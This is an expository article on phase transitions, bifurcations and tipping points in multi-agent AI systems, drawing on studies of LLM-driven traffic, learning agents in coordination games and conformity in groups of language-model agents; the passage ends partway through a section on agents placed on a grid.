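# Phase transitions and tipping points in multi-agent AI systems

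## What counts as a phase transition or a tipping point

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents whose actions affect one another, such as trading programs in the same market or chatbots that read each other's answers. The group's behaviour can change abruptly even when its make-up or surroundings change only slightly. Researchers describe these abrupt changes with terms borrowed from physics and mathematics, chiefly "phase transition", "bifurcation" and "tipping point". The terms have different exact meanings, but people writing about AI often use them interchangeably.

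In a simple example from simulated traffic, Qi and Guan (2026, *Sustained Heterogeneity*) put 22 cars on a circular track 230 metres long and used a large language model (LLM), GLM-4-Flash, to drive some of them. Every half second, the model received a car's speed, the gap to the car in front and the trend over the past five seconds, and output a change in target speed. The other cars followed a standard formula that computes acceleration from speed and gap, and ordinary code kept the LLM cars from colliding. The set-up copies a 2008 experiment by Sugiyama and colleagues, in which 22 human drivers on a track of the same length produced stop-and-go waves even though nothing blocked the road.

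The simulated traffic flowed steadily without LLM cars, and adding them brought congestion. Over runs of 300 seconds, traffic jammed in none of the three runs with two LLM cars, three of the ten with four, six of the eleven with five, and all ten with six.

Those eleven runs had the same settings. Qi and Guan attribute the split to chance in the model's answers, since an LLM samples its output and can respond differently to the same situation. In one logged moment, three cars had gaps of 5.0 to 5.5 metres and were closing on the car ahead at similar speeds. Two cut their target speed by 0.1 metres per second and the third raised its own by 0.5. Mismatches like this shrink the gaps until one car has to brake hard, the car behind it brakes too, and a wave travels backwards round the ring. With five LLM cars, chance determines whether enough mismatches coincide to start a wave. Noise alone does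 not have this effect. When Qi and Guan gave a fleet of ordinary cars strong random jolts, the standard deviation of their speeds reached 0.16 metres per second, against 2.12 in a fleet made up entirely of LLM cars.

The number of LLM cars is the control parameter here, the quantity the experimenter varies. Density could also be the control parameter. With 14 cars on the track, the change came at about 11 LLM cars, but with ten cars, traffic flowed freely even when the LLM drove all of them.

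An order parameter is one number that summarises the collective state. Qi and Guan sort their runs by average speed, with free flow above 7.88 metres per second and congestion below 7.53, and none of the 46 runs they sorted fell in between. But the perfectly smooth traffic without LLM cars averages 7.81, which is between those thresholds. The spread of speeds separates the two outcomes better. In the runs with five LLM cars, it was between 0.18 and 0.82 when traffic flowed and between 1.33 and 2.65 when it jammed. *Taming Spontaneous Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves: A Computational Mechanism Design Perspective* (2025) also favours the range of speeds over the average as an order parameter.

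An attractor is a collective state, or a repeating pattern of states, to which the system returns after small disturbances. Either smooth flow or a circling stop-and-go wave can be an attractor. If both are attractors under the same settings, the ring is bistable, and history or chance determines which one it settles into. A tipping point is the value of the control parameter, or the starting state, beyond which the group moves to a different attractor. On this ring, the tipping point would be about five LLM cars.

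Qi and Guan interpret the split at five LLM cars as two attractors, but some simulations may have ended before a jam formed. Stop-and-go waves form at random moments, as the same 2025 paper on traffic waves notes, so a run that flows for 300 seconds might have jammed at 400. In that case, free flow with five LLM cars would be slow to break down but not an attractor. Longer runs, and runs that begin in a jam, would help settle this. The runs that Qi and Guan describe begin with evenly spaced cars at or near their target speed. Bistability is still plausible. *Taming Spontaneous Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves: A Bifurcation Perspective of A Dynamical Map* (2025) reports that in ordinary mathematical models of ring traffic, smooth flow survives small disturbances but a large enough one sets off a lasting jam, with an unstable oscillation marking the boundary.

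### Bifurcations and hysteresis

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey of the dangers of interacting AI systems, Hammond and colleagues (2025) write that small external changes can cause a phase transition, by which they mean an abrupt qualitative shift in overall behaviour. Such changes include the arrival of new agents and distributional shift (a change in the situations that agents meet). Formally, they write, a phase transition corresponds to a bifurcation, which creates or destroys attractors. Their example is a group of learning agents whose equilibria change in number and stability as the agents' rate of exploration changes.

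A bifurcation is a change in the number or stability of a system's attractors as a control parameter passes a critical value. Bose and Ghosh (2019), in *Bifurcation and Criticality*, work through a small example from biology. A population of size x grows at the rate x(1 − x) and loses members at the rate bx/(a + x), so that

dx/dt = x(1 − x) − bx/(a + x).

With a fixed at 0.2, the control parameter is b, the strength of the losses. At b = 0.32 the equation has three steady states: 0 (extinction), 0.2 and 0.6. The states at 0 and 0.6 are attractors. The state at 0.2 is unstable, because a population slightly above it grows to 0.6 and one slightly below it dies out. As b rises, the unstable state moves up and the upper attractor moves down. When b reaches 0.36, they merge at x = 0.4 in a saddle-node bifurcation, or fold. Above that value of b neither exists, so every population collapses to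 zero.

Setting b back to 0.32 does not undo the collapse. The few survivors still die out because their population starts below 0.2. A small population can recover only once b falls below 0.2, where extinction stops being stable. Hysteresis is this failure of a system to return to its earlier state when the control parameter returns to its earlier value. Between the two critical values, the outcome depends on whether b came from above or below. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) also finds hysteresis in a model of how AI use spreads while people's own skills change, where a temporary push across the boundary has a permanent effect. Experiments with LLM agents have produced hysteresis loops too. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) measured one in groups of 50 in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, and *Coherence-Driven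 Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports one for the spread of beliefs.

The pitchfork bifurcation suits a group that chooses between two equivalent options. Let X be the lead of one option over the other, with zero for an even split, and let R measure how far the agents' tendency to follow one another exceeds a critical strength. Near the bifurcation,

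dX/dt = RX − X³.

While R is negative, the even split is the only steady state, and it is stable. Once R turns positive, the even split becomes unstable and two attractors appear, at X = √R and X = −√R. The group has to settle on one option, and the equation is symmetric between the two. The change is continuous because √R grows smoothly from zero.

A bias toward one option, H, changes the picture:

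dX/dt = RX − X³ + H.

Even a slight bias removes the pitchfork bifurcation. The favoured option gains its lead smoothly as R rises, and the opposite attractor appears through a saddle-node bifurcation only when R is large enough that 2(R/3)^(3/2) exceeds |H|.

### Where the equation of the two ideas holds

Hammond and colleagues treat "phase transition" and "bifurcation" as two names for the same thing, but the two have different requirements. The population model above bifurcates with a single variable and no randomness. A phase transition in the strict sense is a change in collective state that becomes perfectly sharp as the number of interacting parts grows without limit. Kadanoff (2009) explains in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* why no finite system can have one. A magnet's equilibrium properties follow from a sum over all possible arrangements of its atoms.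 Each term in the sum is positive and varies smoothly with temperature and magnetic field. If the sum is finite, it is also smooth, and so is its logarithm, from which physicists compute the magnetisation. A break in the magnetisation therefore requires an infinite sum.

Physicists distinguish first-order transitions, in which the order parameter jumps, from continuous ones, in which it moves away from zero without a jump. A block of iron has so many atoms that its difference from an infinite system is invisible, but the difference is visible in a group of 22 cars or 50 chatbots.

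The two ideas coincide in mean-field models, where each agent responds to averages over the population instead of to individuals. As the group grows, individuals' random choices cancel out in the average, which then follows a deterministic equation that has bifurcations. For a magnet in which every atom responds to the average magnetisation m, the equation near the critical temperature is h − θm − m³/3 = 0, where h is the external field and θ is the relative distance above the critical temperature. Bose and Ghosh point out that this has the same form as the steady state of the biased pitchfork. The claim of Hammond and colleagues holds in this case, because the infinite magnet's continuous phase transition is the pitchfork bifurcation of its equation.

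Jumps need more care, even in mean-field models. According to *Mean Field Limits for Interacting Diffusions in a Two-Scale Potential* (2017), a phase transition requires new steady states that have lower free energy than the old one. Free energy is the quantity that a large system at equilibrium minimises. When H rises slowly from negative to positive in the biased pitchfork, with R fixed at a positive value, the first-order transition lies at H = 0, where the two attractors have equal free energy. The old attractor disappears later, at the saddle-node at H = 2(R/3)^(3/2). Between these two points, the old state no longer has the lowest free energy, but the group can stay there for a long time.

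How long a group stays near one attractor depends on its size. *Large-time behavior of finite-state mean-field systems with multi-classes* (2021) describes how a large finite population follows the mean-field equation for a while, then leaves one attractor by chance and stays near another for a long time. *Non-equilibrium time-dependent solution to discrete choice with social interactions* (2021) finds that the average wait between such switches grows exponentially with the number of agents, so doubling the group roughly squares the wait. A small noisy group therefore has long-lived states where the deterministic equation has attractors, and it can leave one before the control parameter reaches the fold.

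None of this necessarily applies to the traffic ring, where each driver reacts to the car ahead and not to an average. Kadanoff recalls that Ising found no phase transition in a line of magnetic atoms with nearest-neighbour coupling, even an infinite one. This is a reason not to assume a transition on the ring, but it does not rule one out, because Ising's result concerns systems at equilibrium and moving traffic is not at equilibrium.

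Some tipping involves no bifurcation. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes three mechanisms in a simple climate model. A parameter may cross a critical level, causing a bifurcation. Noise may push the system over a boundary while every parameter stays constant. Or a parameter may change so fast that the system cannot keep up with its moving attractor and crosses the boundary, although a slow change of the same size would not have caused tipping. By the same reasoning, a group that absorbs new agents one at a time might tip if they all arrived together, and a test for critical levels alone would miss this.

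### Telling a transition from a crossover

Experiments on agents usually produce a curve of the order parameter against the control parameter. A steep stretch in this curve does not establish a phase transition, because it can appear even when the agents do not interact. Suppose every agent answers a question alone, and each switches from "no" to "yes" over the same narrow range of some setting. The share of "yes" answers in the group then rises just as steeply. A steep curve does not establish a bifurcation either, since a single attractor can move quickly as the control parameter changes.

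Experimenters can distinguish a phase transition from a crossover, which is a steep but smooth change, by varying the group size. They measure the width of the change, for instance the range of the control parameter over which the order parameter covers most of its rise, and repeat this with larger groups. As the group grows, the width shrinks toward zero at a phase transition but settles at a fixed value at a crossover. In the example of the independent agents, the width never narrows, because a larger group only gives a less noisy measurement of the same curve.

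Particle physicists have used this test on the change from ordinary nuclear matter to a hot quark plasma. The susceptibility, which measures how strongly the order parameter responds to a small push, peaks near the change. According to *QCD Phase Diagram* (2009), the peak's height grows in proportion to the volume and its width shrinks in inverse proportion at a first-order transition, while at a continuous transition the peak grows as some power of the volume. In the calculations, the peak kept its height and width as the volume varied by a factor of eight, so the change is a crossover.

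Recovery time is a related check for a transition in groups of agents. In *Spectroscopy of phase transitions for multiagent systems*, Zagli, Lucarini and Pavliotis (2021) gave a small push to simulated populations of 2,000 to 32,000 coupled agents. Population size hardly affected the response away from the transition, but at the transition larger populations took longer to recover.

The size test can mislead when the range of sizes is small. In *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, De Nobili (2026) found one group of LLM agents whose peaks grew almost exactly as theory predicts for a true transition, although the agents barely influenced each other. Coupling, or how strongly an agent's choice depends on the choices of others, therefore needs to be measured separately.

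Qi and Guan made a first attempt at the test with 44 cars on a 460-metre track, the same density as on the small ring. When the LLM drove about 27% of the cars, none of three runs met their criterion for congestion, whereas all ten runs on the small ring had jammed. At 23%, all three runs on the large ring flowed freely. If the tipping point were a fixed share of LLM cars, the larger ring should have jammed at least as reliably at 27%. Qi and Guan suggest that a wave on the longer track must pass twice as many cars that dampen it. The tipping point may therefore have moved to a higher share, which they did not test, or the change may fade as the ring grows. The time limit could also explain the result, because at the measured speed of 5.2 metres per second a wave needs about 44 seconds to go round the small ring and 88 to go round the large one, yet both rings had 300 seconds in which to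 jam. Qi and Guan call the change a phase transition, but concede that they have too few runs for a formal analysis of the effect of size. The evidence supports an abrupt change on a ring of 22 cars, probably with two long-lived states, but does not settle whether it is a phase transition in the stricter sense.

### Feedback loops, chaos and sudden learning

Hammond and colleagues classify the best-known collapse among automated agents, the flash crash of 6 May 2010, as a feedback loop rather than a phase transition. In a feedback loop, a system's output returns as its input and amplifies or dampens what follows. For example, one program's sale lowers the price, which prompts the next program to sell. During the crash, the US stock market lost roughly a trillion dollars in 15 minutes, while trading volume ran at almost eight times its level in the same period a day earlier. Later studies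 concluded that high-frequency trading algorithms did not cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market.

A feedback loop is a mechanism that can operate without any change in the system's parameters or attractors. The concepts overlap because amplifying feedback is a common source of bistability. But to show that the crash was a phase transition, one would have to identify the control parameter that crossed a critical value and show that the change gets sharper as the number of traders grows. The size and speed of the fall don't establish either of these.

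Chaos is a different kind of unpredictability, in which two almost identical starting states soon lead to quite different paths even though the system's parameters stay fixed. Hammond and colleagues cite work in which chaos becomes the norm in some learning set-ups as agents are added, but in 2025 they knew of no case in frontier AI systems. The ring with five LLM cars is unpredictable in a more limited way. Each run has one of two recognisable kinds of outcome, but nobody can say in advance which it will be.

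The survey also mentions "grokking", in which a neural network's errors on unseen examples drop suddenly, long after its errors on the training examples have levelled off. Machine-learning researchers often call this a phase transition too, but it happens inside one network during training and doesn't depend on the number of agents.

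## How a small change in exploration moves a group of learning agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* takes its example of a phase transition from *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Leonardos and Piliouras, 2020). The agents in this example learn by trial and error. An agent explores when it tries actions that currently look worse than its best one, in case they turn out to be better. A slight increase in exploration can change how many equilibria the group has. Designers often vary exploration during training, for instance by starting high and reducing it to zero.

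The agents use Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate Q of the reward from each action. After taking action i and receiving reward r, it moves the estimate part of the way toward r:

Q_i ← Q_i + α(r − Q_i).

It then chooses at random among its actions, with probabilities proportional to exp(βQ_i). With a large α, old rewards fade quickly from the estimates. With a large β, small differences between estimates make large differences in behaviour. If an agent collects many rewards before each change in behaviour, chance averages out and the probabilities follow a smooth equation, which gives "smooth Q-learning" its name:

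(dx_i/dt)/x_i = β(r_i − r̄) − α(ln x_i − L).

Here x_i is the probability that the agent chooses action i, and r_i is that action's expected reward. The averages of r_i and ln x_i, weighted by the agent's action probabilities, are r̄ and L. The first term shifts probability toward actions with above-average rewards, and the second shifts it toward actions the agent rarely chooses. The exploration rate δ = α/β is the weight of the second term relative to the first.

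The probabilities stop changing when each x_i is proportional to exp(r_i/δ). Economists call this state a quantal response equilibrium. When δ is near zero, each agent almost always takes its best action, and the state approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing its own action alone. When δ is very large, every action is equally likely. An agent's rewards depend on what the others do, so several equilibria can exist at the same δ. Multiplying α and β by the same factor changes the speed of learning but not the equilibria.

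### The Stag Hunt

In the Stag Hunt, two agents each choose between cooperating and playing safe. They earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1.5 each if both play safe. If only one cooperates, it earns nothing and the other earns 2. Against a partner that cooperates with probability x, cooperating earns an average of 2.5x − 1.5 more than playing safe, so it is the better choice only when x is above 0.6.

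For two identical agents that cooperate with the same probability x, the equilibrium condition becomes

ln(x/(1 − x)) = (2.5x − 1.5)/δ.

Leonardos and Piliouras present the result as a surface of equilibria. The numbers below come from solving their formula with these payoffs.

| Exploration rate δ | Cooperative attractor (x) | Unstable equilibrium (x) | Safe attractor (x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.200 | 0.99 | 0.65 | below 0.001 |
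| 0.341 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.013 |
| 0.363 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.018 |
| 0.400 | none | none | 0.027 |

At δ = 0.341, agents that start with a probability of cooperation above 0.75 settle at 0.90, and agents that start below 0.75 end up playing safe almost every time. As δ rises, the cooperative attractor and the unstable equilibrium approach each other, and near δ = 0.363 they merge in a saddle-node bifurcation. Just beyond that value, the probability of cooperation falls from about 0.82 to about 0.02, and each agent's average payoff falls from 2.37 to 1.48.

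Reducing δ to zero afterwards leaves both agents with a payoff of 1.5, down from the 3 they earned before either explored. The hysteresis is more severe than in the previous section's population model, which could recover once the losses fell far enough. Here the safe attractor exists at every value of δ, so no slow change in the agents' shared exploration rate restores cooperation.

The agents end up playing safe because exploration pushes both toward choosing at random. Against a partner who cooperates half the time, cooperating earns an average reward of 1.5 and playing safe earns 1.75. Game theorists call the safe outcome risk-dominant because playing safe is the better choice for an agent that knows nothing about its partner, even though joint cooperation yields twice as much.

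### Gains, losses and timing

The same mechanism can help a group. Leonardos and Piliouras prove that for any M, however large, there is a game in which agents that explore heavily for a while and then stop end up with at least M times the payoff of agents that keep exploration low. There is also a game in which the heavy explorers end up with at most 1/M of the low explorers' payoff. In both cases, it is enough for one agent to explore heavily.

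The proof constructs the two games. In the first, each agent gets 2M if both cooperate and 2 if both play safe, while a lone cooperator gets 0 and its partner gets 2M − 1. A period of exploration lowers cooperating agents' payoffs from 2M to 2. The second game raises the lone cooperator's payoff from 0 to 1.5, which makes cooperation risk-dominant, and exploration then raises the payoffs of agents that began by playing safe from 2 to 2M. The effect is unbounded only in that M can be arbitrarily large. Within any single game the payoffs limit it, and in the Stag Hunt above the agents lose half their payoff. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* mentions the unbounded loss but not the unbounded gain.

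*Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which more exploration helps agents cooperate. Two agents play a prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting always earns more in the current round, but any defection ruins their environment. Both then earn nothing until it recovers, which has a 5% chance of happening each round. When the agents value the future and explore little, cooperation and defection are both attractors, and only about half of the starting states lead to cooperation. With three times as much exploration, the defecting attractor vanishes in a bifurcation and every starting state leads to cooperation. Even more exploration, however, weakens cooperation.

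Changing exploration moves the agents in a predictable direction in the Stag Hunt because both rank the outcomes alike. In the Battle of the Sexes, the two agents rank the outcomes differently, and they earn nothing unless they choose the same option. If both choose the first option, agent 1 earns 1.5 and agent 2 earns 1. If both choose the second, agent 1 earns 1 and agent 2 earns 2. Leonardos and Piliouras raised and then lowered agent 1's exploration once. Which equilibrium the pair reached depended on whether agent 2's exploration went through a similar cycle or started high and steadily fell.

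The Stag Hunt and the Battle of the Sexes behave differently because their equilibria, plotted for all pairs of exploration rates, form surfaces of different shapes. In the Stag Hunt, the surface has two separate pieces, and agents that have dropped to the lower piece cannot return through gradual changes in exploration. In the Battle of the Sexes, the surface is connected, and heavy exploration can leave the agents near the boundary between the two outcomes. Small differences in timing then determine which outcome they reach as exploration decreases.

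### From two idealised players to larger groups

Real groups have more than two agents, and their learning is noisier than a smooth equation. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (Yang, Piliouras and Basanta, 2017) addresses the first problem by treating each player as a large population of similar agents, so that x is the share of a population taking an action. In one of its examples, 5% of the first population initially uses its first action. Raising that population's exploration until only one equilibrium remains, then returning it to its original level, leaves the share at 99.7%. This interpretation fits a mean-field model, but not small groups or agents that deal repeatedly with particular partners.

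Some instabilities are also invisible with two players. In the influencer's game of Lovett and Fu (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of the Influencer's Game in Resource Landscapes*, N players choose positions on a line along which a resource, such as an audience, is spread unevenly. A player's influence falls off with distance as a bell curve of width σ, and at every point the players share the resource in proportion to their influence there. The control parameters are this reach σ and the number of players, rather than exploration. When reach is wide, everyone gathers at the average position of the resource. This gathering becomes unstable when σ falls below

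σ* = σ_B √((N − 2)/(N − 1)),

where σ_B is the standard deviation of the resource. For two players σ* is zero, so they never separate. In the main example σ* is 0.189 for three players and 0.239 for six. By the same formula it is about 0.218 for four, so at a reach of 0.21 three players would stay together and a fourth would make the gathering unstable.

Lovett and Fu derived the threshold for players that know exactly how a small move would change their payoff. They then replaced these players with independent Q-learning agents that knew only their own positions, moved on a grid and chose partly at random. The bifurcation still occurred, but at a lower reach of about 0.169 with three agents and 0.226 with six. They suspect that the grid hides small advantages of moving away from the centre. In these two cases, narrowing reach would have crossed the formula's threshold before the bifurcation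 occurred, by about 11% and 5% of σ*.

The bifurcation is a pitchfork, so the players drift apart gradually. More dramatic changes occur when the reach is narrower. In the three-player game with exact knowledge, the players begin to chase one another in endless cycles at a reach of about 0.158. At a reach of 0.05, they always split into a pair and a single player, and their starting positions determine which side the pair is on.

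A population of learners can also change abruptly without a phase transition. Muñoz-Gil, Lopez-Incera and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent aggregation from collective foraging*, trained groups of 25 or 50 simulated foragers to find targets they could not see. Each forager saw only the other foragers within a narrow cone, and whether any of them had recently found a target. It earned a reward for each target and nothing for staying near others. When the foragers could see less than about six steps ahead, they searched as if they were alone. When they could see farther, they wandered at random, changing direction at almost every step, until a successful forager came into view. They then moved straight toward it, which made them cluster.

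The group-size test shows that the change is a crossover. Muñoz-Gil and colleagues enlarged the arena along with the number of foragers and measured the interval of visual range over which the share of runs ending in clusters rose from 10% to 90%. The interval narrowed at first but levelled off at a width of about 0.09, around an onset of 6.2. That width is only about 1.5% of the onset value, so the change is still abrupt for anyone running such a group. Near the onset, foragers with the same fixed policies ended up either scattered or clustered, depending on where they started. Some of the steepness may come from the individuals, because training produced a different search strategy on each side of the onset.

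Other groups of learning agents come closer to a true phase transition. In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), cooperation among reinforcement learners with reputations falls discontinuously as the temptation to defect rises, with a bistable range between high and low cooperation. The evidence for hysteresis comes from runs with different random starts, which show bistability more directly than they show that cooperation fails to recover when temptation falls again. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, found that the boundary between cooperating and defecting populations sharpens as the number of learners increases from 10 to 1,000. A phase transition would produce this sharpening, but they did not measure whether the boundary's width shrinks toward zero.

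### What pauses, reversions and limits could do

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests that regulators could require safeguards for adaptive agents in safety-critical areas. These include pausing interactions or returning agents to earlier strategies when the group's behaviour crosses a threshold. For the most important systems, regulators might also control whether agents update at the same time, limit the size and frequency of updates, or cap the number of agents. The paper describes these proposals briefly and doesn't test them, but the models above give some idea of when each would work.

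A pause gives operators time, but it changes neither the exploration rate nor what the agents have learned, so a slide toward an unwanted attractor resumes when the pause ends. Suppose that δ in the Stag Hunt has risen to 0.37 and the probability of cooperation has begun to fall from 0.82. If the operators stop exploration while that probability is still above 0.6, the agents return to full cooperation. If they only lower δ to 0.341, they have to act before the probability falls below 0.75. An alarm set at 0.8 would leave some time to act in both cases, but one set at 0.5 would go off too late.

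After cooperation collapses, lowering the exploration rate to its earlier value does not bring it back, but also restoring the agents' earlier strategies could. At an exploration rate of δ = 0.341, any pair whose probability of cooperating is put back above 0.75 climbs to 0.90. At δ = 0.37 the restored agents would fall again, so the operators need to reset both. If the agents use Q-learning, the operators also need to restore the estimates Q from which each agent computes its probabilities, or the next update will undo the change. Restoring only one agent is risky because, against a partner who cooperates about 1% of the time, it earns about 0.04 by cooperating and about 1.5 by playing safe, so it will probably stop cooperating before its partner starts.

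Reversion also lasts only if the old state was an attractor, meaning that the population returns to it after a disturbance. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated populations playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each learner adjusts how readily it cooperates after its partner has cooperated or defected. They disturbed populations that had reached a cooperative equilibrium, in 500 simulations with equal learning rates and 500 with varied ones. Cooperation recovered in none of the simulations with equal rates. It recovered in all of those with varied rates, because slow learners kept reciprocating while the others defected. With equal rates, a return to the old strategies would therefore last only until the next disturbance.

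This result also complicates limits on learning updates. In the Stag Hunt, a limit that scales down the whole update slows the fall but leaves the tipping point at 0.363. A limit that weakens only the response to rewards lowers β, which raises δ. With α at 0.03, for example, cutting β from 0.10 to 0.08 raises δ from 0.30 to 0.375, past the tipping point, and the agents switch to playing safe. In Wolfe and Plotkin's populations, learning rates spread between 0.01 and 0.39 led to cooperation, while a uniform rate of 0.2, the same average, led to universal defection. A cap that makes fast learners more like slow ones might therefore remove the variety that sustains cooperation, although Wolfe and Plotkin did not test a cap.

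Keeping agents from exploring at the same time looks more promising in the Stag Hunt. If one agent explores while the other always takes its best action, the formula gives a tipping point of about 2.5 instead of 0.363. Staggering exploration may not help in the Battle of the Sexes, where a different schedule might only change which outcome the agents reach.

The effect of capping the number of agents depends on the game. In the influencer's game, fewer players can narrow their reach further before they split. But the Stag Hunt tips with only two agents. Wolfe and Plotkin also found that when learning includes small random errors, a population with equal learning rates reaches cooperation while an isolated pair does not.

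In *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games*, Wolpert, Harré and colleagues (2010) recommend staying away from such edges even if this lowers payoffs, because a small disturbance can push the players over and restoring their old settings will not bring them back. This requires watching rewards as well as the exploration rate. They show that a tax on payoffs has the same effect on the equilibrium as more random behaviour, because only the ratio of rewards to exploration matters. For example, Stag Hunt agents with a δ of 0.2, which looks safe, would tip if their rewards shrank by about 45%.

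## How conformity, shared bias and group size affect agreement among language models

Reinforcement learners become more or less cooperative because their rewards change their behaviour. Language-model agents can shift their answers together without learning, because each agent's answer depends on its prompt, which can include the other agents' choices. Whether a group agrees depends on how strongly each agent follows the others and which answer it initially favours, and the number of agents changes the effect of both.

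### The majority force

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, gave groups of LLM agents a choice with no right answer. The agents started evenly split between two opinions. At each step, one randomly chosen agent received a list of all the other agents and their current opinions, and replied with the opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no instruction to agree, no promised reward and no memory of earlier steps.

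The researchers labelled the two opinions k and z because models are strongly biased toward some words over others, such as "yes" over "no". A slight bias remained even with letters, so they swapped the labels at random between steps to cancel it.

In groups of 50, with about ten updates per agent, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached unanimity in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. Llama 3 70B moved toward agreement, but the runs ended before it reached unanimity.

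Let m be the average opinion, counting one option as +1 and the other as −1, so that m is 0 for an even split and 1 or −1 for unanimity. For nine of the ten models, the probability that an agent chose the first option closely followed a single curve:

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1].

The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1. De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force. It is the coupling in this experiment and is unrelated to the β in Q-learning. At β = 0, an agent chooses at random. At β = 2, an agent that sees a 75–25 split joins the majority 88% of the time. Unlike the other models, GPT-3.5 Turbo leaned slightly against small majorities.

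The curve determines whether a majority can sustain itself. The average new opinion of an updating agent is P − (1 − P), which equals tanh(βm). The group's average therefore moves toward tanh(βm) and comes to rest when

m = tanh(βm).

An even split, m = 0, satisfies this equation for every β. Near zero, tanh(βm) is almost equal to βm, so a small lead shrinks if β is below 1 and grows if β is above 1. At β = 0.9, updates reduce a lead of 0.10 toward 0.09, and it keeps shrinking until the group is evenly split. At β = 1.1, they raise the same lead toward 0.11, and it grows until m is about 0.50, a split of roughly three to one. This is the pitchfork bifurcation again, with β − 1 in place of R, and in an infinite group it is a continuous phase transition.

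### Why large groups stop reaching unanimity

Full agreement takes a much stronger majority force β than a three-to-one majority does. In a unanimous group, an updating agent switches to the other opinion with a probability of about e^(−2β). About N·e^(−2β) agents therefore switch during one round of N updates, which is fewer than one when β exceeds (ln N)/2. This threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. De Marzo and colleagues derive it by asking when ordinary random fluctuations are large enough to carry the group from its equilibrium to unanimity. The time to reach unanimity grows with the logarithm of N above the threshold but exponentially below it, so a large group below the threshold in practice never becomes unanimous.

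For most models, β also fell as the group grew. The critical group size is the size at which the falling β meets the rising threshold. It was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still above the threshold at 1,000, the largest size tested. In one demonstration, researchers gave 150 Llama 3 70B agents ten rounds to agree and split the group by opinion whenever it failed. The group broke up over ten iterations of this process, and a fragment of 25 agents quickly became unanimous.

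The critical size does not mark a phase transition. Llama 3 70B still has a majority force β of about 1.7 at its critical size of 30 agents, well above 1, so a somewhat larger group loses unanimity but keeps a lopsided majority. There would be a critical size even if β did not fall as the group grew. At a constant β of 2, the threshold for unanimity would exceed β at about 55 agents.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are out of date. The journal version, published in *Science Advances* in 2026, does not appear to add newer figures. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* describes ten models from the same three families and gives the same limits. The critical size rose roughly exponentially with a model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but that trend is based on fewer than ten models. In *Artificial intelligence agents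 spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, De Marzo told Dolan (2026) that following a majority is only an ingredient of coordination and does not show that agents can collaborate on complex tasks.

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) attributes the decline of β to how agents read the list of opinions. Models identified a strong majority, such as 75–25, at every group size, but some detected weak majorities less reliably as the list grew. When Itkin added the tally of opinions to GPT-4o's prompt, its β stopped falling. Counting tests by De Marzo and colleagues complicate this explanation. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow a majority in groups of 20, yet it named the more frequent letter in 80% of closely balanced lists of 501 letters, slightly more often than GPT-4o. Itkin also found no decline with list length when GPT-4o only had to report which opinion was more common. GPT-4o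 can evidently read a long list accurately when that is its only task, but is less accurate when it must also choose an opinion itself.

Itkin found no critical group size for the newer models Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-chat, but he defines the critical size as the point where β falls to 1 and the majority disappears, not where unanimity is lost. This partly explains why his estimate for GPT-4o is about 900 instead of 80. DeepSeek-chat's β stayed near 1.9 in groups of every size, so it has no limit by Itkin's criterion, but by the (ln N)/2 criterion it would stop reaching unanimity at about 45 agents.

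### When a preference competes with conformity

Few real questions are as neutral as a choice between k and z. In the 2026 study that measured a hysteresis loop, De Marzo and colleagues therefore added a bias h to the rule:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

A bias of 0.2 has the same effect on an agent as an extra lead of 0.2 for its favoured option. They fitted this rule to nine newer models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemma 3 27B, on 100 pairs of opposing positions such as globalism and nationalism. A group can settle on either answer only if β is above 1 and the size of h is below

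√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β).

This limit is about 0.27 at β = 2 but only 0.02 at β = 1.1, so a weakly conforming group follows even a slight preference. More than 60% of the pairs fell within the limit for Gemma 3 27B, and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. Gemma groups that started evenly divided between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always moved to self-identification. When 90% of the agents started with biological sex classification, nearly all the groups stayed there. Gemma's bias towards renewable energy over fossil fuels was too strong for an initial majority against it to last, and every group ended up favouring renewables.

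To check the boundary, De Marzo and colleagues started groups with 95% of agents on the side the model disfavours, using 20 pairs per model. Groups inside the boundary mostly stayed on that side, and those outside it mostly returned to the favoured side. The models ran with reasoning switched off or at its minimum, so these percentages may not hold for models that reason before answering.

### Agreement that comes from bias alone

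De Nobili studied agents that see far less of the group. Each agent occupied a square on a grid whose opposite edges join, and saw only the answers of its four nearest neighbours. When asked which state it would like to have, it replied "yes" or "no". The agents ran on Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4 mini or Mistral 7B, all small models. The control parameter was the sampling temperature. Higher temperatures make an LLM's choice of words more random.

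To separate coupling from bias, De Nobili grouped the logged updates by k, the number of neighbours holding "yes" minus the number holding "no", and fitted a straight line to the log-odds of a "yes":

ln[P/(1 − P)] = 2(H + Jk).

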